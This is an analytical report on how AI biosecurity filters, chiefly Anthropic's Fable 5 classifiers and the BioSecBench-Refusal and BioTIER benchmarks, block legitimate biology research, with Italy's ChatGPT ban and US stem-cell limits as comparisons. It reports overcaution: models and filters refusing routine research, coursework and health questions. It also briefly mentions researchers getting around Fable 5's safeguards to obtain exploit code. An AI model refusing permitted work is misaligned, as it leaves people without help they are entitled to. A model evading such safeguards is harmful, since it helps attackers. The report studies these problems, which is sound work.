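Blocking a request doesn't necessarily reduce the number of sessions counted as biology research. If the system sends a blocked question about a virus to Opus 5, the session probably still counts. The labels give the subject and the task but not the quality of the help, so a session with a weaker answer looks the same as one with the best answer. The count falls only if the biologist gives up or moves to another tool. The records could therefore understate both the demand for help and the harm from blocking it.

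Bench work probably explains more of the overall gap than the restrictions do. Scientists also rarely use Claude to collect clinical data, and it could not examine patients even without a filter. In smaller subfields such as virology or toxicology, though, the filter could have a large effect without visibly changing the total for biology.

Anthropic could separate the two explanations with its existing records by comparing virology with another subfield that has a similar mix of desk and bench work but few guarded subjects. If analysis sessions fell in virology but not in the other subfield after a stricter filter was introduced, the filter would be the likely cause. A fall in both would point to something else. The classifier's errors at the subfield level would make the comparison less precise, so Anthropic would need many sessions.

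Outsiders can't run this test. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on how people use AI is "concentrated in a handful of labs", and that the labs' analyses often answer questions the labs chose. It describes a pilot where three outside groups designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data for them. The same arrangement could show how often the filters redirect biologists to a weaker model, and whether those biologists come back the following week.

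## How often legitimate biology is blocked

Some evidence of how often Anthropic's filters block biologists' requests comes from the company's statements about Claude Fable 5 and from two benchmarks that measure how often AI models refuse harmless work. The company's usage records don't show how often this happens.

### Fable 5 from June to August

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. Vetted partners could use the same model without these safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash when users learned that biology and chemistry questions would go to an older model. According to AIChief's *Claude Fable Dodges the Powerhouse of the Cell*, which retells a report by The Verge, Fable 5 declined even basic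 biology questions, and Anthropic called the safeguards intentionally "overly conservative".

The most detailed complaint is an anonymous biologist's guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written while a US export-control order had taken Fable 5 offline. The biologist wrote that the launch filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and suspected that a past interest in biology could be enough to get all of a user's questions blocked. That is plausible, because Anthropic says its classifiers check a user's stored memory as well as the latest message.

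In early August Anthropic narrowed the filter. The company sorts biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. It aims to block the first two, and also blocks some of the third as a safety margin in case the classifier makes a mistake. At launch the margin was very wide. To shrink it, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules for what to guard, and retrained it on new examples.

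Anthropic says the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Patients could now get help with lab results and symptoms, students with coursework, and doctors with more of their clinical questions. Virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update reached Anthropic's own apps first and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later.

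### What the percentages hide

An average over all users is a poor measure of how often biologists are blocked, because they are a small share of the people who use a general assistant. Suppose that professional biologists account for 2% of a million sessions, and that a filter interrupts half of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. It would interrupt 10,000 sessions with biologists and 9,800 others, or about 2% of the total. The company could truthfully say that its safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions, even though they interrupt half of biologists' sessions. The claim would still be true if the filter interrupted every biologist's session.

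The 85% reduction has a similar problem, because it combines everyday questions with research. In another invented example, the launch filter causes 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on research. If the update removes 850 everyday fallbacks and no research ones, the total falls by 85% but researchers notice no change. Research's share of fallbacks rises from a tenth to two-thirds. Anthropic hasn't published the split between everyday and research fallbacks, but it checked that the new classifier would still generally block dual-use research, so most of the improvement probably went to people outside the laboratory.

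A more useful figure would be the share of professional biologists' requests that the filter blocks, separately for fields such as virology and ecology. Anthropic's usage study already sorts research sessions by subfield, so the company could probably calculate this.

### The argument over the danger

Anthropic accepts these blocks on legitimate biology because of its test results on how much Fable 5 could help an attacker. As evidence that such attackers exist, it cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which reports that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

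The anonymous biologist replies that nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the tests, so readers have to trust that the company designed and graded them well. The biologist therefore looked at BioMysteryBench, a set of biological data problems that Anthropic shares with applicants, and found apparent mistakes within an hour. One problem asked which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another asked which sample contained a particular bacterium, but the DNA in the "correct" sample matched a fungus almost perfectly.

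These errors are only weak evidence about the secret tests, which other staff may have written more carefully. The biologist also concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. Mechanize sponsored the post, and the post borrows part of its argument from Mechanize's essays. The company builds training environments for AI developers and has an interest in lighter regulation of AI.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, makes a narrower and stronger criticism. Anthropic let outside testers check a near-final version of the model for some other dangers, such as how it might behave when working autonomously, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. The review recommends one, partly because Anthropic's conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence.

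Anthropic's interests are mixed. It loses customers if biologists hate its filter, but claiming that a model is dangerously good at biology advertises the model. The company is also moving into drug development. Business Standard reports that it has built a wet lab and told a San Francisco audience in June that it would run early-stage drug programmes. Anthropic said it used a combination of its Mythos and Opus models for its protein-design work, at a time when it blocked life-science research in its most capable model for everyone else, so for a while its own scientists could use a tool that most of their competitors couldn't.

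In the post, the biologist argues that progress in medicine depends on slow experiments with living systems, which no amount of reasoning can replace. If that is right, blocking a clever model would do less harm to drug development. But the biologist ends by saying that such models could save millions of lives. Both claims can be true only if the models help a great deal with the work surrounding the experiments.

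### Refusals of routine research tasks

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes BioSecBench-Refusal, which tests AI agents on whole research tasks. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, based on analyses in published papers, and 46 "red-team" tasks, which resemble ordinary research but conceal something dangerous. The team ran both sets through 16 configurations, each pairing a language model with software that lets it use tools and work in steps.

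Agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks, depending on the configuration. Claude Opus models refused the most of both. Nearly every configuration refused a larger share of the harmless routine tasks than of the red-team tasks, which disguised hazardous work. The gap widened from biosafety level 1 (harmless microbes) to level 3 of 4 (serious pathogens).

Most refusals came from a filter at the provider's interface, which checks requests separately from the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused only another 4%. Developers could therefore recover much of the lost work by improving the filter, without retraining the model.

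LatchBio argues that the filters react to the wording of a request, not the biology. The routine tasks contained many words that suggest danger, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious ones. The benchmark's design therefore made it likely that agents would refuse more routine tasks than red-team tasks. LatchBio also cites a correlation of 0.91 between refusal rates on the two sets across configurations, but this is weak evidence of the cause, because a cautious developer would block more of both sets whatever its filter looked for.

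The team then asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. LatchBio sees the results as a sign that more reasoning could help, because GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the harmless routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter stopped. That was a third of the harmless tasks that reached it, compared with about one in fifteen when it was asked to do the work.

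The 61 tasks come disproportionately from sensitive fields, so the 74% figure is not the chance that an average biologist gets blocked. The sample is also small, and even a single configuration's 40% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. LatchBio reports no result for Fable 5. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells data software to biotech companies and gains if AI agents can do more of their work. Its partner in the project, American Wetware, is openly frustrated with the safeguards.

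### Refusals of short questions

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* is much more reassuring. SecureBio is a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, including deliberate ones, so it has reason to favour strong safeguards. It tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by fifteen specialists with doctorates. Most of the models answered nearly all of the harmless questions, and the most cautious one still answered 75%.

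| | BioSecBench-Refusal | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items | 61 research tasks | 144 questions |
| Items to refuse | 46 tasks that conceal a hazard | 398 questions, 149 of them about dual-use research |
| Tested | 16 configurations | 52 models |
| Harmless items refused | 7% to 74% | 0% to 25% |
| Other items refused | 1% to 62% | under 10% to almost 100% |

One reason for the difference is that an agent's task has many steps, and the filter can stop any of them. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, a single question gets through 98% of the time, but a 20-step task gets through only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

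Another reason is that the groups count different things as mistakes. SecureBio thinks models should answer the 149 questions about dual-use research for verified researchers only. A model that refuses all 149 when the public asks and answers all 144 harmless questions gets a perfect score on BioTIER. But an unverified virologist with a good reason to ask all 293 questions would get no answer to about half of them. BioTIER therefore measures how well a model keeps to SecureBio's boundary, while LatchBio's routine tasks measure what happens to real research on both sides of it.

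The average over 52 models also isn't the right figure for a scientist who wants the best model, because many of the 52 are old or small and have weak safeguards. The models that refused more of the dangerous questions also refused more harmless ones, mostly those close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Virologists and toxicologists routinely ask such questions, while an ecologist might never ask one.

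Refusal rates also go out of date quickly. Over about three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse almost 30% more of the risky questions, but no more of the harmless ones, after Google added a filter at its interface. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Google's change suggests that a developer can tighten its safeguards without refusing more of SecureBio's harmless questions. Vaccine researchers may still have lost some help, because the risky questions include dual-use research.

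### Why nobody knows the false-positive rate

A filter that uses only the text of a request can't distinguish a virologist from an attacker who types the same question. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their writers decide in advance which tasks are harmless, whereas real requests come unlabeled.

Anthropic says its false-positive rates for biology are among the lowest of any subject it guards, but it doesn't publish them. The rates presumably leave out some harmless requests, because Anthropic means its safeguards to cover dual-use research. If a vaccine developer's question about growing a virus triggers the classifier, the developer gets a weaker answer, but the classifier has worked as intended. Anthropic also charges users for biology requests that it blocks before the model has answered, including those it blocks by mistake. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on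 its safeguards.

Most blocked requests can be legitimate even when the false-positive rate is low. If researchers send 100,000 biology requests and attackers send ten, a filter that blocks 5% of the researchers' requests and nine of the attackers' has a false-positive rate of 5%, but 5,000 of the 5,009 requests it blocks came from researchers. To work out either figure, the company would have to know who the attackers were, which is hard even after the fact. Business Standard reports that Anthropic said it had found examples where its systems could have been used towards biological weapons development, and that the claim met some scepticism.

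Developers could get a better estimate from scientists whose identity and purpose they have checked. By default, Anthropic keeps vetted users' conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It could run the public filter over those conversations without blocking anything and count how many the filter would have stopped. Nearly all of these users are legitimate, so nearly every conversation it flagged would be a false positive. The estimate would be a little too high for biologists in general, because people apply for vetted access when their work is sensitive.

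### An interrupted request is not a lost finding

Even a perfect count of blocked researchers would measure interruptions rather than lost science, because a biologist can often reword the question or use a substitute. Stephen Francis, for example, planned to keep using Claude Science even though it had refused some of his team's questions.

The gap between restricted and unrestricted models can close quickly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which it had reserved for vetted organisations, scored 79.1% on the 24-hour protein-binder test, while the later Opus 5.5, which needs no vetting, scored 82.6%. A biologist who couldn't get Mythos 5.1 might have matched it soon afterwards with Opus 5.5. The comparison favours Opus 5.5, which took the test without its usual safeguards.

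But counting refusals can also understate the harm, because discouraged users drop out of the count and because one block can affect much more than one question. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the old question may trigger the filter again because it is still in the conversation. An agent that stops halfway through a long analysis may leave its user with nothing usable.

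### Who gets vetted access

Both companies have tried to reduce the cost by checking who their users are. Anthropic's scheme is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser limits on biology. It took shape slowly after the June launch:

- On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, working with the US government.
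- In early September the programme was open by invitation only, to selected American organisations, according to R&D World.
- By November any life-science researcher could apply, but access to Mythos 5.2 still went only to organisations that passed the check.

The August announcement also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. Anthropic verified that each applicant led a research group at an academic or non-profit institution, but passing that check didn't lift the restrictions on biology.

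Vetted users also accept conditions, including 30-day storage of their conversations. This is a real obstacle for a drug company that keeps its candidate molecules secret. Anthropic is building a system that would leave the data on the customer's own servers. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing exemption from storage, but Anthropic mentions no such exemption for life scientists.

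OpenAI vetted the users of GPT-Rosalind from the model's launch in April 2026. For its separate programme for life-science institutions, OpenAI reviews each applicant's biosafety and security measures and its planned use of the models. Institutions that pass get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks some of their requests. Neither company appears to have published how many people or institutions have access or how many applicants failed, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the blocked biologists these schemes help.

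People who work on biosecurity disagree more about who will pass checks than about whether checks are needed. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience finds it frustrating when chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations help the Covid virus spread, but thinks refusing is the right decision, according to a TIME article carried by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, points out that legitimate researchers are harder to define outside American institutions. Many of the diseases that most need research are common in countries where few laboratories have a contract with an AI company.

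### Removing the knowledge from the model

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, which leaves less for a filter to block. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models' accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%. If guessing gives 25% and an unfiltered model scores 55%, for example, the filtered one would score about 45%. The researchers report no loss of beneficial abilities.

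*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model trained without text on dual-use biology stays ignorant of it. According to the University of Oxford, its researchers did the study with EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained the finished models on the missing subjects, as an attacker with a downloaded copy might. After 10,000 further training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), the models still did badly on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge. Their general abilities matched those of models trained on unfiltered text. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and an attacker with more money could train them for longer.

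Neither result shows that filtering is harmless to biology. "General abilities" are averages over many subjects, so they would barely change if a model lost most of its knowledge of virology. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* targeted dual-use text, which by definition includes material that vaccine researchers use. A fair test would compare the filtered and unfiltered models on ordinary virology, immunology and toxicology, the subjects closest to what the filter removed.

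The loss would also be harder to see than a refusal. A model that was not trained on a subject may give a vague or wrong answer without indicating that anything is missing, and a refusal benchmark would count that as an answer. Scientists could supply the missing papers themselves, but the model would still have no training in the field.

Filtering is also harder to undo for people with a legitimate need. Anthropic can relax the classifiers on Mythos for a vetted biologist, because the model still has the knowledge. If a filtered model is hard for an attacker to retrain on virology, it will probably be hard for its developer to retrain too. To serve vetted virologists, the developer would have to train and guard a second, unfiltered model.

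## What earlier cut-offs did to research

Past cut-offs are more informative than counts of blocked requests, which don't show what the blocked researchers did next. When a government or company suddenly withdrew a tool or limited funding, economists could compare public records of the work before and after. Few such cases involve AI, and the best measured one concerns programmers.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

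Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023 and lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The ban came without warning and had nothing to do with how well Italian programmers were working, so it makes a good natural experiment. Two teams studied its effect on GitHub, a code-sharing website that records the time of every change.

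*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the first and most dramatic result: the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Output here means only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. On an average day 2.4% of the developers published one, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. A release is the last step of weeks of work, so the ban may have only postponed some of them.

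A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this analysis with one using a larger sample and broader measures. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for much longer. The two studies' findings conflict, most sharply for beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
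|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a programmer did any productive work that day | Number of code changes, proposed changes and new projects |
| All programmers | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
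| Newer users | Up about 8% (accounts opened since 2017) | Down 15.2% (newest quarter of accounts) |
| More experienced users | No significant change | No significant change |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A programmer who makes two changes a day instead of ten still counts as active for Kreitmeir and Raschky, so their measure would miss that slowdown. The different periods don't explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues' first week of the ban contains the same four working days, and output that week was already about 8% below its level just before the ban.

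Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newer users' output rose because ChatGPT had been holding them back, often giving them faulty code whose errors they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. If they are right, the effect is specific to the models of 2023, and beginners would lose more if they were cut off from a more accurate assistant. The rise in output was only marginally significant and shrank after two days, but there is firmer evidence that project owners accepted more of the newer users' changes.

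The 6.4% fall has a wide margin of error, from about 2% to about 10%. It is also concentrated in the first week of the ban, which ended on Good Friday, and the fourth, which included Italy's Liberation Day. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but that would not account for people who took extra leave around a holiday.

Output was back at its earlier level in the four weeks after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues say the newest users did not fully recover, but they also report no significant difference between these users' output before and after the ban, so the evidence for lasting harm is weak. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, another marginal result.

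The studies also disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Italians could still use Claude and Google's chatbot Bard. Bonabi and colleagues' account is more convincing because it gives the dates when each became available in Europe, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes code, kept working throughout. If programmers had switched to it, output should have held up better in the programming languages that Copilot fully supports. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using those languages and by 8.5% in the others, a difference in the expected direction but well within the margin of error.

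Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT despite the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country, jumped after it took effect, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Because people could evade the ban, the studies measure a smaller effect than losing ChatGPT altogether would have had.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

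OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. At first, opening an account required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

Researchers trained a classifier to spot abstracts polished by ChatGPT and ran it on more than 300,000 preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv. By August 2023, about 22% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT, compared with 11% from countries with legal access to it. China's first major legal chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of that month.

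In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, before Google announced a rival, ChatGPT use on the biology and medicine sites was the same in countries with and without legal access. On arXiv, it was about two percentage points lower in countries without access, a difference that could be due to chance. Scientists in the barred countries therefore found ways to use ChatGPT almost immediately. They could buy accounts and foreign phone numbers online, or send requests through intermediaries.

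The restriction may still have reduced use in China, because Chinese scientists gain more than British ones from help with written English and might otherwise have used ChatGPT even more. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found that use was no lower in the barred countries. This makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible because countries differ in many other ways, including how much pressure scientists are under to publish in English.

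The study detects abstracts polished with ChatGPT, which are among the easiest things to produce through a borrowed account. A scientist might paste in an abstract but hesitate to send months of unpublished data through a stranger's server. The study also measures use rather than output. Papers that showed signs of ChatGPT got slightly more views but were not cited more or published in better journals, so even an effective ban might have done little harm to science at that stage.

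A limit based on location is also easier to evade than one based on content. OpenAI's rule depended on a user's apparent location, which a foreign phone number could change. A safety classifier checks what the user asks, so it would still block a virologist with a foreign phone number.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Researchers everywhere lost Fable 5 for roughly 18 days in June 2026, soon after its release. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science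 for pharma researchers* adds that the government was also concerned about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, the government lifted the order, and Fable 5 was due to return on 1 July.

Neither account estimates how much research the suspension interrupted. The suspension would also be a poor test of the loss to biology, because Fable 5's launch filter already sent almost all biology requests to an older model, so most biologists lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Physicists and programmers lost more, but they had barely begun to rely on the model, and they still had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and older versions of Claude.

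Vetted users of Mythos 5 stood to lose more because they had the same model without the biology safeguards. A group of American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including partners abroad. Anthropic could compare what the two groups did in the following weeks. But few of the users may have been biologists, and the American organisations that regained access early may have been unusual in other ways.

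### Limits on stem-cell funding

The longest restriction whose effects have been carefully measured predates these AI tools. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The research was controversial because the cells come from embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to make and study new lines. However, mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, which made them less useful for developing treatments. A laboratory that used federal money for old lines and private money for new ones had to keep the two physically separate.

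Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American research. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many papers cited them each year, separately for authors in the United States and elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998 with an American discovery, and no new policy affected it. They did not use research on animal or adult stem cells as the main comparison because blocked scientists could have switched to it.

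In an invented example, citations to the RNA papers triple between 2000 and 2003 both in the United States and abroad. Citations to the stem-cell papers also triple abroad, from 100 to 300. American citations to the stem-cell papers start at 100 too, so they would be expected to reach 300. If they reach only 190, American stem-cell research would be about 37% below the expected level.

The actual shortfall was 35 to 40%, concentrated in 2001 to 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did less well. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners were also affected less than papers by Americans alone. Furman and colleagues conclude from interviews with stem-cell scientists that the leading universities found other money and that some scientists continued their work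 with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

The policy also brought the field its first federal grants, so the baseline for this estimate is unusual. The shortfall is relative to what American scientists would have produced if their field had developed as it did abroad. It probably includes some effects of uncertainty as well as the rule itself, because the new administration had frozen grant applications for months before the decision.

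### Work that moved abroad

The 35 to 40% shortfall is for American research, and the loss to science as a whole could be much smaller. Suppose American and foreign laboratories would each have written 100 papers without the policy. If foreign laboratories still write 100 and American ones write 62, the Americans are 38% short and the world loses 19% of its papers. But if some of the work moves abroad, foreign laboratories might write 120 papers and American ones 75. Measured against the foreign total, the Americans would again be about 38% short, although the world would have lost only 5 papers out of 200.

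Furman and colleagues also assigned each paper to the country of its corresponding author. If an American scientist let a partner in Israel or Britain take that role, the paper counted as foreign even when much of the work took place in the United States. This could make the shortfall look larger than it was.

AI companies' restrictions usually apply in every country, so scientists can't get around them by working with a colleague abroad who uses the same product and have to use a different tool.

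### How good the substitutes are now

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, and the developers can't cut off a user later.

A small comparison from September 2026 suggests that open models can be good enough for some biology. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides describes giving them a question from his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist. The question was about saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that an enzyme can destroy their DNA, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. The models had to search the literature and explain why the method works best in very salty conditions, and Quick graded their reports.

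| Model | Score at high effort | Score at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 60% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 70% | Setting not available |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested |

Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The cheapest complete answer came from DeepSeek and cost four cents. All the reports were factually accurate and differed mainly in how well they handled conflicting studies.

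Constantinides concludes that the open models matched Opus on this question, but at equal effort only Kimi K3 did as well as Opus 5. The 85% scores came from a setting he did not use with Claude. DeepSeek's score changed by 25 points between two settings of the same model, as much as the gap between the best and worst reports in the whole test. With one question and one grader, who also wrote the question, the ranking could easily change if the test were repeated.

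The test shows that a biologist whom Opus 5.5 turns away can get a useful literature report elsewhere within minutes. It doesn't show how much Quick lost by being refused, because nobody knows how well Opus 5.5 would have answered. It is also weak evidence about long analyses or new molecular designs, where the strongest models may be further ahead. Quick could recognise a good answer, whereas a student who had to switch to an unfamiliar model might not notice its mistakes.

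A more informative comparison would give perhaps 100 research tasks from virology, toxicology and drug design to both the best open-weight model and a restricted model with its safeguards switched off. Graders would not know which model had written each answer. The gap between the two models' results would be an estimate of what a blocked biologist loses on such tasks.

According to Turner, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same cybersecurity vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic was trying to get its model back at the time, so it had an interest in making this claim, and the vulnerabilities may have been easy to find.

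### How far these cases apply to AI models

A restriction on an AI model usually takes away less than the stem-cell policy did. A scientist without money or usable cells can't do the experiment at all, while a virologist whose requests Fable 5 refuses can still do it with less help in planning and data analysis. The initial drop in output should therefore be well below 35 to 40% unless the blocked model is much better than anything else available.

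Researchers may also recover faster from losing an AI model. American stem-cell researchers needed two or three years to find new money and partners, but AI developers release stronger models every few months, so a biologist may soon have a substitute as good as the blocked model. That isn't guaranteed, because developers tend to put stronger safeguards on stronger models. Opus 5.5 refused a question that Opus 5 had answered, so a biologist who switched to the newer model would have lost help on that subject.

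The Italian ban lasted about four weeks, which was too short to show the effects of a long restriction. A ban of that length can interrupt a programmer's routine, but a scientist who expects a tool to return within a month has little reason to drop a project that needs it. A restriction with no end date could also stop people from starting such projects, and that loss would not appear in records of unfinished or slower work.

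The recovery of the leading American universities may be the best guide to which institutions a restriction on AI models would harm most. These universities had donors, lawyers and foreign contacts that smaller institutions lacked, and the same advantages help an institution pass an AI company's vetting. If large institutions get access first, a field's total output could look normal again while smaller laboratories are still behind. Anyone who measures the effect of a restriction should therefore report results separately for different types of institution.

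## Calculating the science lost to a restriction

Economists counted the missing American stem-cell papers years after the policy began. Anyone who wants to estimate the science lost to an AI restriction while it is still in force has to use the number of researchers affected, the time they go without the model, and how much less they get done with a substitute. The drop in output is the hardest of these to estimate because AI speeds up only some of a scientist's work.

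### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes a scientist 100 days without AI, and an assistant can help with 38 of them. If it makes that part of the work four times as fast, the 38 days shrink to 9.5. The other 62 days stay as they were, so the project takes 71.5 days and the scientist works 1.4 times as fast overall. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work s times, the whole speeds up by a factor S:

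S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs on extra processors. As the assistant gets faster, f/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup, S, approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work that the assistant speeds up. With f = 0.38 the ceiling is about 1.6, because even an instant assistant leaves 62 days of work in a 100-day project. If 40% of a scientist's time goes on physical work that AI can't speed up, the ceiling is 2.5.

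The formula adds up working time, which can differ from the length of a project. Faster analysis saves hours for a biologist who analyses last month's data while this month's cells grow, but the project finishes on the same day. The saved hours raise output only if the biologist can spend them on other work, which may need equipment or money that the laboratory doesn't have.

### Failed attempts and checking

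It is easy to overestimate s, because AI sometimes fails and a person then has to do the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's coding agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If people spend a tenth of the normal time on instructions and checking, and redo every failed task from scratch, the average task takes 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64 of the normal time. That makes s about 1.6, even if the agent works instantly. With f = 0.38, the scientist would work only 1.16 times as fast overall.

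This calculation is pessimistic, since a failed attempt often contains something useful and people can correct an agent as it works. The result also depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished one. The same calculation gives an s of about 3.2 for monitoring and under 1.2 for writing the code.

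Anthropic found a similar pattern in two million transcripts from November 2025, half from its chat product and half from software connected to Claude. Complex tasks offered larger time savings, but Claude failed at them more often. According to The Decoder, the company has cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half.

People's impressions of their own speed are a poor substitute for measuring S. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

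Bottlenecks could explain some of this gap, though the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 1.9 figure covers about a year, most of it before the newest model existed, and benchmark scores are at best an indirect measure of research output. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Still, 12 is almost certainly too high an estimate of a research team's overall speed-up.

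### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the study of 207,049 research sessions, includes an economic model of how much AI could raise scientific output. Its lead authors, Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff, present the results as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not as forecasts, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*.

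In one scenario, AI gets no better than it is now, but scientists use it widely. In a far more ambitious one, AI does every non-physical part of research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives these multiples of output:

| Field | Today's AI, widely used | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3 to 4 |

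The figures for today's AI fit the bottleneck formula well. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that current AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If AI did that work instantly, output would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, with a median of 1.6. The results for chemistry and statistics lie at either end of this range. The model therefore seems to assume that the work AI can do takes people almost no time, which leaves little room for failed attempts and checking.

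新智元 also wrongly converts the 38% into almost two days of a five-day week. The percentages refer only to time spent on research, and Anthropic's catalogue of research tasks excludes 63.4% of researchers' time, which goes to work such as teaching and reviewing. AI would take over 38% of the remaining 36.6%, which is about 14% of the week, or 0.7 days.

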